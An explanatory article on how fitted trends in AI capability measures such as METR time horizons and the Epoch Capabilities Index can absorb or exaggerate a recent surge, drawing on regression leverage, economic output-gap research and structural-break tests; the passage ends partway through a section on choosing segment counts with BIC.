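# Fitting trends to AI capability data that include a recent surge

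## What is a capability trend, and what does it mean to remove one?

A capability trend is a line or curve fitted to the scores of AI models against their release dates. Forecasters use it to judge whether a new model is unusually strong for its date, to check whether progress has changed pace, and to estimate when models will reach a level that none has reached so far. These judgements get harder when the data include a surge, a short period in which measured capability rises clearly faster than before, whether or not the faster pace lasts. The scores from the surge help to set the line that forecasters then compare them with. The problem is a practical one, since measured progress appears to have sped up in 2024 and analysts disagree about how to interpret Claude Mythos, a family of models that Anthropic built in 2026.

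Tracking a long trend requires a measure that stays useful for years, and a single benchmark (a standard test with a fixed set of problems) rarely does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, have each built a measure that covers a much wider range of capability.

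### Time horizons

METR's measure expresses capability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, from single steps of about a second to software projects of up to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and estimated the rest. AI models then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

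p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task a model can manage, with human time as the unit, and not how long the model can work alone, as the name might suggest. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and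 had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons from two seconds to 110 minutes span a factor of 3,300, so analysts plot them on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. A straight line on such a plot means a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Equal heights on the plot are not necessarily equal steps in difficulty, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. In these estimates, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,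 although both are tenfold gains. So a steep stretch of the plot may partly reflect where the models were on the task scale at the time, rather than a faster pace of research.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version of it

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does without human timings. It gives each model one number, which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks at once. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who adapted item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and assumed that

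score = σ(α(C − D))

where α is a slope that differs from benchmark to benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. With α at 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model two units below it scores 12%.

A computer searches for the values of C and D that best reproduce the known results. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This works because the results overlap, so two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares benchmarks with both. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also requires at least four benchmark results for each model. The search fits all the values together, so new results for other models can change a model's score.

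GPT-5 mini at its medium setting, which Epoch AI gives an ECI value of about 142, scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. The scale is linear by design, so a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it, and analysts can fit a straight line to the scores without taking logarithms first. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

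Anthropic has its own variant of the ECI, called the AECI. According to the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public data with its own test results, for a total of about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. This lets the company score models it has not released. However, few tests and models link the public data to the internal data, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values directly with public ECI values.

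### Fitting a line and taking it away

The simplest trend is a straight line, y = a + bt, where y is the score (or the logarithm of the horizon), t is the release date and b is the slope, the gain per unit of time. A model's residual is its observed score minus the line's value at its release date. Fitting the line by least squares means choosing the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared residuals.

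Four hypothetical models, released six months apart, have horizons of 8, 16, 64 and 128 minutes. Base-2 logarithms are convenient here because they count doublings.

| Months since first release | Horizon (minutes) | Log₂ of horizon | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 2.9 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 4.3 | −0.3 |
| 12 | 64 | 6 | 5.7 | +0.3 |
| 18 | 128 | 7 | 7.1 | −0.1 |

The line rises by 2.8 doublings a year, so the doubling time is 12 ÷ 2.8, or about 4.3 months. The third model's horizon is 64 minutes, which is 0.3 of a doubling above the line's value of 52 minutes. If the analyst uses natural logarithms, the doubling time in years is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the yearly slope.

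Ho and colleagues used this conversion to put their capability trend into METR's units. Their frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and one unit of capability corresponded to 3.69 units of log horizon, which makes about 2.03 a year. Dividing 0.693 by 2.03 gives roughly a third of a year, or four months. (Their main text says five months and their footnote four; the arithmetic supports the footnote.)

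Detrending means subtracting the fitted line and keeping only the residuals. The last column of the table is the detrended series. The sixteenfold growth is gone, leaving only small departures from the line in either direction. These departures depend on both the scores and the line, so a different line through the same four models would leave different ones.

Most analysts fit only the frontier series, the models that each set a new best score when released, because a cheap or small model's score is weak evidence of how far the field has advanced. Near-ties require judgment. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 on the AECI, nominally its highest score so far, against 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5. The difference was far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, and the company left Opus 5 out of the frontier series when it calculated changes in slope. Selecting record-setters also favours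 models whose scores came out too high by chance. Such a model enters the series easily and may then keep out a later model that is really a little better.

### Which baseline for which purpose

A trend line's baseline period is the stretch of data used to fit it, and the choice of period can change whether a model counts as above or below trend. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time of models' time horizons at about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Suppose one model is on the trend line and another, released a year later, has ten times its horizon. With a 196-day doubling time, the line rises 3.6-fold in that year, so the new model is well above trend. With an 89-day doubling time, the line rises about 17-fold, so the same model is below trend.

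A baseline for judging one model should end before that model appears and before any surge it may belong to. Anthropic does this with Claude Opus 5, which it compares with a line through the frontier as it stood before Claude Mythos Preview.

To measure a change of pace, an analyst compares two baseline periods separated by a breakpoint, the date at which the fitted trend is allowed to change. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For this kind of measurement, the data must include the surge, but only after the breakpoint.

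Extrapolation requires a different baseline, drawn from the period whose pace will continue. A forecaster who leaves out a recent surge assumes it is over, while one who fits only the surge assumes its pace is permanent. The scores alone are not enough to decide between these assumptions. Kwa and colleagues forecast an earlier date from the 2024–2025 trend than from the full trend.

### Jumps, bends and curves

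Capability can rise above an old trend in several ways. In a level shift, capability jumps once and then continues at the old rate, so the points on a plot move up to a second line parallel to the first. In a slope change, the rate makes a lasting change, so the points follow two straight lines that meet at a corner. In smooth acceleration, the rate keeps rising, so the points follow a curve that steepens without a corner.

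The residuals from the old line show the difference numerically. In this example, an index used to gain 10 points a year, and a change starts at month 0.

| What changes | Residual after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift: a single jump of 5 points | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Slope change: from 10 to 15 points a year | +2.5 | +5 | +7.5 |
| Smooth acceleration: the yearly rate itself rises by 10 points each year | +1.25 | +5 | +11.25 |

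In all of these cases, a model released at month 12 would be five points above the old line, so an analyst with only that model could not tell the cases apart. The analyst would need several later models, measured well, to see whether the gap stays constant, widens steadily or widens faster and faster.

On a time-horizon plot, a straight line represents exponential growth, so an upward bend means the doubling time is getting shorter. METR compared an exponential with a hyperbolic curve, which bends upward, and found that the exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better. That result is for the whole period, so it does not rule out a change near the end. Epoch AI notes that its method for detecting an acceleration assumes a single breakpoint, whereas a real acceleration might be more continuous.

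### Why the data are thin

Record-setting models are rare. METR's January 2026 estimates covered 14 models on its enlarged set of tasks, and only 11 had been state of the art. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models for 2024 and 2025, so they had low confidence in a trend fitted to those years alone.

The data points are also unevenly spaced in time. Developers release models on their own schedules, and METR's series includes only three models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) from 2019 until GPT-4 in 2023. Some gaps exist because METR has limited staff time and does not promise to measure every model. In mid-2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

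Each score is also uncertain. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in January 2026, with an interval from 170 to 729. (It corrected a calculation error that March, so its later figures differ somewhat.) The top of that interval is more than two doublings above the bottom, or about half a year of progress at the 89-day pace and over a year at the 196-day pace. On the AECI, the interval for Claude Opus 5 ran from 158.0 to 167.3. Anthropic calculates its intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so they show how much a score depends on the choice of benchmarks.

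The slope of the trend is less uncertain than the horizons of single models, which have wide intervals. A set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI models raises all their horizons together and barely changes the slope, which is why Kwa and colleagues trusted their trend more than any one horizon. But changing the tasks can still change the slope. When METR moved from 170 to 228 tasks, its horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with largely the same models in the sample.

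Measurement is weakest at the top of the scale, where any new surge would show. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in METR's enlarged set had a measured human time, and METR treats horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on that set. Similarly, most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to determine Claude Mythos Preview's score precisely. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. METR's updated plot adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but a new mix of tasks can also change the trend's slope,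 as the change to 228 tasks did.

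## How can a fitted trend hide the surge it includes?

One unusually high score pulls a least-squares line up towards itself, so an analyst who measures how far that score lies above the line gets too small a number. The size of the error depends on how many other scores there are and on the date of the unusual one.

### One high score

If a score moves up by one point and the analyst refits the line, the line's value at that date rises by a fixed fraction of a point, as the course handout *Simple Linear Regression VI* explains. Statisticians call this fraction the score's leverage, h. Stanford's *Diagnostics II* describes it as the weight that an observation has in its own fitted value. For a straight line,

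h = 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S

where n is the number of scores, t is the date of the score in question, t̄ is the mean of all the dates, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from that mean. Leverage is lowest in the middle of the series and highest at the ends, which is where the newest model always is.

Suppose a new score lies exactly on the line fitted to the other scores. Adding it doesn't change the line, so its residual is zero. If the score is instead d points higher, the line rises by hd at that date, which leaves a residual of d − hd, or (1 − h)d. A score's residual from a line that includes it is therefore always 1 − h times its distance from the line fitted without it.

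In an invented series of nine quarterly scores, the last score is 6 points above the line fitted to the other eight. Its date is four quarters after the mean date, and S is 60, so h is 1/9 + 16/60, or 0.378. Including the last score in the fit raises the line by 2.3 points at that date, which shrinks the surprise of 6 points to a residual of 3.7. The same surprise in the middle of the series would leave a residual of 5.3, because h there is only 1/9.

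The high score also makes the line steeper. It adds d(t − t̄)/S to the slope, which here is 6 × 4/60, or 0.4 points a quarter. Anyone who extends the line therefore adds 1.6 points a year to the forecast because of one model.

Gaps between releases make this worse. If the ninth score comes a year after the eighth instead of a quarter, its leverage rises to 0.59, and the 6-point surprise leaves a residual of only 2.4. Short series have the same problem. The last of the four hypothetical models in the earlier table has a leverage of 0.7. It is a third of a doubling below the line through the first three models, but only a tenth of a doubling below the line through all four. If Kwa and colleagues' seven frontier models for 2024 and 2025 were evenly spaced, the last would have a leverage of 0.46.

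Standard checks may not flag the problem. A popular rule, given in RPubs' *Leverage Points*, is to examine more closely any point whose leverage exceeds 4/n. With evenly spaced dates, the last point's leverage is (4n − 2)/(n(n + 1)), which is always below 4/n, so the rule never flags the newest model. Penn State's *Influential Points* advises that high leverage only gives a point the potential to distort a fit, and that the analyst has to investigate whether it does.

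For a single score, dividing the residual by 1 − h gives the score's full distance from a trend fitted without it (3.7 ÷ 0.622 ≈ 6), with no need to refit. *Outliers and Influential Points* (Shalizi, 2015) covers this leave-one-out calculation and also leaving out several points together, which is the case that matters for a surge.

### A surge that lasts

A surge usually contains several models, which together raise the fitted line. In another invented example, an index starts at 100 and rises by 8 points a year for two years, then by 15.5 points a year. The 16 quarterly scores have no noise. The table compares five of them first with the line fitted to the nine scores up to the change, then with the line fitted to all 16.

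| Years since first score | Score | Old line (first nine scores) | Excess over old line | Line through all 16 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 | 96.9 | +3.1 |
| 1 | 108.0 | 108.0 | 0 | 108.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 116.0 | 116.0 | 0 | 119.7 | −3.7 |
| 3 | 131.5 | 124.0 | +7.5 | 131.1 | +0.4 |
| 3.75 | 143.1 | 130.0 | +13.1 | 139.7 | +3.5 |

(The residuals come from unrounded values.)

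The line fitted to all 16 scores rises 11.4 points a year, a pace at which the index never grew. It grew 8 points a year before the surge and 15.5 during it. The recent pace is 1.94 times the earlier one, but only 1.36 times the fitted slope. A full year into the surge, the index is 7.5 points above its old path and 0.4 above the fitted line. The last score is 13.1 points above the old path but 3.5 above the fitted line, hardly more than the first score, which is 3.1 above it.

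Leaving out only the newest model does little to reveal the surge. Its score is only 4.5 points above the line fitted to the other 15, because six earlier scores from the surge still raise that line. To see the full 13.1-point gap, the analyst has to leave out every score from the surge.

The share of the fitted period that the surge takes up determines how much of it the slope absorbs. If L is that share, and the scores are numerous and evenly spaced, then

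slope of the single line = old slope + (3L² − 2L³) × (new slope − old slope)

With the same two rates, a surge that fills the last quarter of the period gives a slope of 9.2, so the recent pace is still 1.69 times the fitted trend. The ratio falls to 1.32 when the surge fills half the period and to 1.08 when it fills three quarters. An analyst who refits the line every few months would therefore see the ratio shrink, as if the surge were fading, even though the index kept growing at the same rate.

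The residuals do keep a trace of the change. They are positive at the start, negative in the middle and positive at the end, and a straight line through straight data would not leave that pattern. Someone who plots all the residuals may notice the bend. Someone who reports only the latest one will not. (With real, noisy scores, deciding whether such a pattern is more than chance takes a formal test.)

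### Curves that bend with the data

A more flexible trend removes even this trace, because its shape changes to fit the surge. If the analyst fits a quadratic, y = a + bt + ct², to the same 16 scores, every score is within 1.4 points of the curve. The last score, which is 13.1 points above the old line, is 0.4 points below the curve.

A quadratic hides more of the surge than a straight line because it has an additional term to fit, and the scores at the ends influence that term most. In the series of nine scores, the last one's leverage rises from 0.38 with a straight line to 0.66 with a quadratic, so the surprise of 6 points leaves a residual of 2.0.

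The curve also makes a change that has already happened look as if it is still going on. Its slope at the last score is 18 points a year, although the index is growing at 15.5, and a year later the slope would be 21.5. So the same fit that makes the latest model look ordinary also projects growth that keeps accelerating.

An exponential curve has a similar effect on an index, but the result also depends on where the scale has its zero, and the ECI has no natural zero. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the 16 scores leaves 2.5 points of the last score's excess. If the analyst first subtracts 60 from every score, which doesn't change the gaps between models, the fit leaves 1.2 points. Time horizons don't have this problem, because time has a natural zero.

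Even without a surge, the residuals from a trend can form meaningless patterns. In a random walk, every change is random and the series keeps the effect of each one, so it drifts for long stretches without having a trend. Diebold (2016) recalls Nelson and Kang's classic 1981 demonstration that removing a polynomial trend from such a series leaves residuals that appear to rise and fall in cycles, although the underlying process has no cycle. If capability partly behaves like this, with each release building on the one before, a few models above trend followed by a few below may only be a result of fitting the trend line.

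If progress is accelerating smoothly, the quadratic is the better description, and there is no separate surge to find. But a small residual from a flexible curve is no evidence that the latest models are ordinary, because the fitted curve would bend toward them whether or not there was a surge.

### Rolling baselines and late breakpoints

A rolling baseline uses only the most recent data, such as the last two years, and moves forward with each new score. The analyst can fit the line to earlier scores only and then compare the new score with it. This works for a single score, but in a sustained surge the early surge models soon enter the baseline for the later ones.

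Suppose the analyst compares each new score in the invented series with a line fitted to the previous eight and extended forward. The first score after the change is 1.9 points above the line. The gap peaks at 3.0 points nine months into the surge and falls to 0.5 by the last of the 16 scores. If the index keeps growing at 15.5 points a year, the next score will be 15 points above the old path. It will still be exactly on the fitted line, because the line will by then match the surge.

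A later return to the old pace would look like a slump. With the same baseline, the index could be as much as 3 points below expectation while growing at its old rate of 8 points a year. Comparing new models with METR's trend since 2024 carries the same risk.

A misplaced breakpoint can also hide part of the surge. Splitting the series at the right date recovers both rates in the example and gives a slope ratio of 1.94. If the analyst places the breakpoint a year late, so that the first 13 scores count as the earlier period, four scores from the surge steepen the earlier line to 10.1 points a year, and the ratio drops to 1.54. A breakpoint a year too early mixes pre-surge scores into the later period, which lowers its slope to 13.1 points a year and the ratio to 1.64. In clean data, then, either error makes the speed-up look smaller. Noise can push the estimate the other way, especially if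 the analyst has tried many dates and kept the most striking one.

Analysts can easily place the breakpoint too late with AI models, because it is tempting to put it at the release that drew the most attention. The faster pace may have begun several releases earlier.

### When the trend carries a jump forward

In the examples so far, the fitted trend understates the surge. A fitted trend can also overstate a surge, if the surge was a single jump and the line represents it as a lasting rate of growth.

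Suppose the invented index rises by a steady 8 points a year but also jumps once, by 6 points, just before the last four of its 16 scores. A line through all the scores has a slope of 9.7 points a year, and a line through the last eight has a slope of 12.6. Two years after the last score, the first line is 2 points too high and the second is 10 points too high. If the 6-point gain is temporary, for example because a few models suited the benchmarks unusually well, both errors grow by a further 6 points.

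So a short baseline is riskiest here, because it has less older data to hold the slope down. The same line can also cause both errors. The line through all 16 scores puts the last one just 1.3 points above trend, which hides most of the jump, and it projects growth that is too fast.

Leaving the surge out of the baseline avoids this error but causes the opposite one if the change is permanent. In the earlier example, where the pace rose to 15.5 points a year and stayed there, the old line predicts a score of 138 one year after the last observation. The actual score would be 158.6, and the gap would grow by 7.5 points every year. The old line would also stop being useful for judging single models, because every new release would count as far above trend, even one that was disappointing by the new standard.

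### The precedent in economics

Economists have long faced the same difficulty with the output gap, the percentage by which an economy's output is above or below its trend. Central banks use the current gap to help judge whether the economy is overheating, but the current figure is at the end of the series, where the trend is hardest to estimate. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, found that later revisions to the estimated gap were about as large as the gap itself.

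Orphanides and van Norden applied eight methods of removing a trend to US output, including a straight line, a quadratic and a line with a break in 1973. For each quarter from 1965 to 1997, they fitted the trend to the figures as they stood at the time and kept only the latest quarter's gap between output and trend. This was the estimate an analyst could have made in that quarter. They then repeated the exercise with the full data as published in 2000 and compared the results.

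For five of the eight methods, the early and late estimates had opposite signs more than 40% of the time, meaning that one placed the economy above trend and the other below it. With the straight line, the signs differed in 49% of quarters.

Part of the revision came from corrections to the published figures, and part from later quarters, which changed the trend. To separate the two, the researchers recalculated each estimate from the final figures, using only the quarters up to that estimate's date. The Hodrick–Prescott filter, a flexible trend that economists use widely, had a typical (root mean square) revision of 1.83 percentage points. Later quarters alone accounted for a revision of 1.60 points and data corrections for 0.66 (root mean squares don't add up in the ordinary way), so better data would not have solved the problem.

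The closest parallel to a surge in AI capability is the peak of an economic boom. At these peaks, every method on average underestimated how far the economy was above trend, compared with its estimates made with hindsight. The Hodrick–Prescott estimates were 2.38 points too low around the peaks, but only 0.30 points too low over the whole period. When the data ended at a peak, the filter treated some of the boom as trend.

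The straight line's estimates were 5.40 points too low at the peaks, but most of that error has a different explanation, since they were also 4.78 points too low on average. US growth slowed permanently in the 1970s, and a line that assumed a constant rate extended the earlier pace, so the economy seemed to be below its trend for years. In this case, the old trend was misleading because the change was permanent. The line with a break in 1973 did much better, with an average revision close to zero and estimates only 0.67 points too low at the peaks. But that depended on choosing the right break, and Orphanides and van Norden assumed that an analyst could reasonably have added it only from 1977, more than three years after the event.

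A judgement in 2026 that a new AI model is above or below trend is likewise an estimate made at the end of a series. Scores from later models can change it even if no existing score is corrected.

### The argument over the Hodrick–Prescott filter

The Hodrick–Prescott filter shows how a trend can behave differently at the end of a series than in the middle. It chooses a trend value g for every date so as to minimize

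Σ(y − g)² + λ Σ(change in the growth of g)²

The first sum penalizes distance from the data, and the second penalizes bends in the trend. When λ is zero, the trend matches the data exactly, and as λ becomes very large, the trend becomes a straight line. Economists usually set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data. Hodrick (2020), in *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data*, recounts how he and Prescott chose this value. They considered a 5% departure from trend to be moderately large, as they did a change of one eighth of a percent in the quarterly growth rate. The ratio of 5 to 1/8 is 40, and squaring it gives 1,600.

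In the middle of a long series, the trend at any date is mainly a weighted average of the data for about five years on either side. At the end of the series there are no later data yet, so the latest observations get more weight. The last observation has a leverage of about 0.20 on its own trend value, compared with about 0.056 for an observation in the middle.

One of Hamilton's main objections in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (2018) is that the filter's trend can absorb a recent change in the data. When he fitted the filter to US stock prices up to 2016, the trend was almost flat through the 2000s, and the crash of 2008 looked like a temporary fall below it. When he recalculated the trend for each date using only the data up to that date, it rose in expansions and fell in recessions. In early 2009, before the recovery appeared in the data, the filter would have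 counted much of the crash as a permanent loss. A surge in AI capability could similarly pull the trend up to meet it until later models show whether the gain lasted.

Hamilton also objected to the usual value of λ. When he estimated λ from a range of economic series, he got values near 1. With λ at 1, the trend is so close to the data that subtracting it leaves little.

His alternative is to forecast each value from data that are at least two years older. A regression predicts output eight quarters ahead from the four latest quarters, and the forecast error is the departure from trend. For a random walk, this amounts to the change over two years. The forecast doesn't use the two years it is meant to judge, much as Anthropic's baseline for Claude Opus 5 stops before Claude Mythos Preview. (The regression's coefficients do come from the whole sample, but Hamilton shows that this matters less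 and less as the sample grows.)

Hamilton's filter has its own version of the rolling-baseline problem. Kamber, Morley and Wong (2024) compared several methods on data that included the Covid-19 pandemic. Hamilton's filter produced a spike in the output gap exactly two years after the pandemic began, because the collapse had by then become the starting point for the forecast. The Hodrick–Prescott estimates also did poorly, and were highly unreliable in the years just before the pandemic. Moura (2024), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter. A Comment on Hamilton*, points out that Hamilton's trend follows the data with a mechanical lag, and that the two filters give cycles with very similar properties in Hamilton's own example.

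Some evidence supports the Hodrick–Prescott filter. Hodrick simulated six kinds of series that resemble US output. Hamilton's method did better on the simple ones, such as a random walk, while the Hodrick–Prescott filter did better when the trend changed slowly over time. Hodrick concluded that the choice depends on what the analyst already believes about the series. Drehmann and Yetman, in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, defend it for the narrower purpose of measuring when credit has grown so far above its trend that a financial crisis becomes likely.

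Franke, Kukacka and Sacht (2024), in *Is the Hamilton regression filter really superior to Hodrick–Prescott detrending?*, ran a similar comparison on 1,000 simulated series for each of two kinds of trend. Each series covered 60 years, with growth slowing from 5% to 3.5% and then to 2%. Because the data were simulated, they knew the true trend and cycle. The Hodrick–Prescott filter's cycles had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.95 with the true ones, compared with about 0.5 for Hamilton's method.

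However, the filter still counted part of the cycle as trend, so its estimated cycles had only about 65% of the true variability. When Franke and colleagues made the trend stiffer by raising λ to between seven and twelve times its usual value, the figure rose to 94%. As with the quadratic and the straight line, a trend that bends more easily absorbs more of a temporary movement.

These results support using the filter to describe the past but give little support for using it to judge the present, because Franke and colleagues dropped the first and last four quarters of each series to reduce the filter's bias at the ends. Hodrick also accepts that the filter weights observations near the ends differently and that this distorts the estimated cycle. A surge in AI capability that began in the past year or two falls entirely within the part of the series where this distortion occurs, and the series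 is far shorter than 60 years of quarterly data.

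## Which tests can detect a change in trend?

A plot of residuals can hint at a change in trend, but noise can also make scores bend by chance. Most formal tests estimate how often chance alone would produce a bend as large as the one in the data. To show how each test works, the examples below add noise to 16 quarterly scores from the invented index, which rises 8 points a year for two years and then 15.5 points a year. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 or 4 points, which is three or six months of progress at the old pace.

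### Checking later scores against the old trend

The simplest test uses only the earlier scores. The analyst fits a line to them, extends it, and checks whether later scores fall outside its 95% prediction interval, the range that would contain 95% of new scores if the old trend continued. The interval is

predicted score ± c × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/S)

where n is the number of earlier scores, s is their typical distance from the line, and t₀ is the date of the new score. The mean date t̄ and the sum S have the same meaning as in the leverage formula, and c comes from Student's t distribution (2.36 for nine earlier scores). The 1 under the root allows for noise in the new score. The other two terms allow for error in the line, which grows the further the analyst extends it.

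| Months after the change | Excess over old line | Half-width, 2-point noise | Half-width, 4-point noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| 21 | 13.1 | 8.4 | 16.7 |

After its pace nearly doubles, the index typically takes a year to leave the interval if the noise is 2 points, but is still inside after 21 months if the noise is 4 points.

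Several high scores in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are all compared with the same line. If the old line is a little too flat, every later score will be above it. The analyst also has to choose where the earlier data end, often with hindsight. Ho and colleagues showed that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. They chose that date because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were about to appear.

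### The Chow test for a date fixed in advance

The Chow test uses all the scores and compares one line with two:

1. Fit one line to all n scores and add up the squared residuals. Call the total S₀.
2. Split the scores at the chosen date, fit a separate line to each part, and add up the squared residuals from both. Call this total S₁.
3. Calculate F = ((S₀ − S₁)/2) / (S₁/(n − 4)).

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, since they could both be the same line. F therefore measures how large the improvement is compared with the noise that remains. The 2 is the number of extra coefficients, and n − 4 is the number of scores minus the four coefficients of the two lines.

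In the invented series with 2-point noise, the squared residuals sum on average to about 131 around one line and 48 around two lines divided at the right date, which gives an F of 10.3. With 16 scores, the 5% critical value is 3.89, which F would exceed only 5% of the time if the trend had not changed, so the test easily detects the change. With 4-point noise, the sums are about 299 and 192, F is 3.3, and the test misses the change.

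A large F statistic from the Chow test doesn't show whether the level or the slope changed, because the test fits both separately before and after the break date. The standard critical values also assume that the noise is equally large throughout and that errors are independent from one model to the next. Models from the same developer may well violate the second assumption. *An Asymptotically F-Distributed Chow Test in the Presence of Heteroscedasticity and Autocorrelation* (2019) relaxes both assumptions but still requires a single known break date.

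The break date must be chosen without using the scores. For example, before looking at any results, an analyst could decide to test the date on which developers adopted a new training method. If the analyst instead picks the release after which the plot seems to steepen, the critical value is no longer valid. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) treats an unknown break date as the more likely case in practice.

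### Searching for the date

*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) traces the usual solution to Quandt, who proposed in 1960 testing at whichever date gives the strongest result, and to Andrews, who developed a general theory of the method in 1993. The analyst calculates the Chow F at every permitted date and keeps the largest value, known as sup-F. Splitting the data at that date also gives the best two-line fit.

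The ordinary critical value is too low when several break dates are tested, because each extra date increases the probability of getting a large F by chance. With 17 models and at least three on each side of the break, there are 12 possible dates. If the 12 tests were independent, the probability of at least one passing the 5% threshold by chance would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true probability is lower, but still far above 5%.

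Results from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight machine-learning research problems, show the size of the correction. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code. One measure, the performance multiplier, compares the model's final result with the best human attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn searched for a break in the logarithm of this multiplier across 17 frontier models, and the largest F-statistic was 7.2.

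An ordinary F table would make this look like strong evidence. For two extra coefficients, the p-value (the probability of an F at least this large if there is no break) is

p = (1 + 2F/(n − 4))^(−(n − 4)/2)

which gives 0.008 here. But after allowing for the search, Jaffe and Sherburn found a p-value of 0.12. The corrected 5% threshold for this series must therefore be above 7.2, compared with 3.81 in the ordinary table.

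They made the correction with a bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets by resampling the real one. They fitted a single line and resampled its residuals to create 3,000 series without a break, then repeated the whole search on each one. The p-value is the share of these series whose largest F was at least as large as the largest F in the real data.

Bai and Perron published tables of corrected critical values in 1998, but these are approximations for long series. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends always using the bootstrap, even when tables are available. But in the simulations in *Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests* (2018), which used series of at least 120 observations, one of two ways of generating the bootstrap's artificial data generally made the tests reject the null hypothesis too often.

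Nearly all tests that search for a break also exclude the first and last few dates, because each side needs enough scores to determine a line. If a surge began with the latest two models, a search that requires three models on each side could not place a break there. Some versions of the test can also miss a very large change. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* cites simulations by Vogelsang in which one version became less likely to detect a change in the average as the change grew, because the change can inflate the test's estimate of the noise.

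Bai and Perron's method extends the search to several breaks. For each number of breaks, the analyst finds the dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals and tests the resulting fit against a single line. When the number of breaks is unknown, one option is to weight the test statistics for one break, two breaks and so on so that they share the same critical value, which makes them comparable, and then take the largest.

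With 17 models and at least three in every segment, there are 12 ways to place one break and 45 ways to place two. Fitting two breaks also requires six line coefficients, which leaves very little data to estimate the noise.

### Choosing the number of segments with BIC

Segmented regression fits a trend made of several straight pieces. An analyst can choose the number of pieces with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity:

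BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of fitted quantities. The analyst fits trends with zero, one and two breaks, using the best dates for any breaks, and keeps the trend with the lowest BIC.

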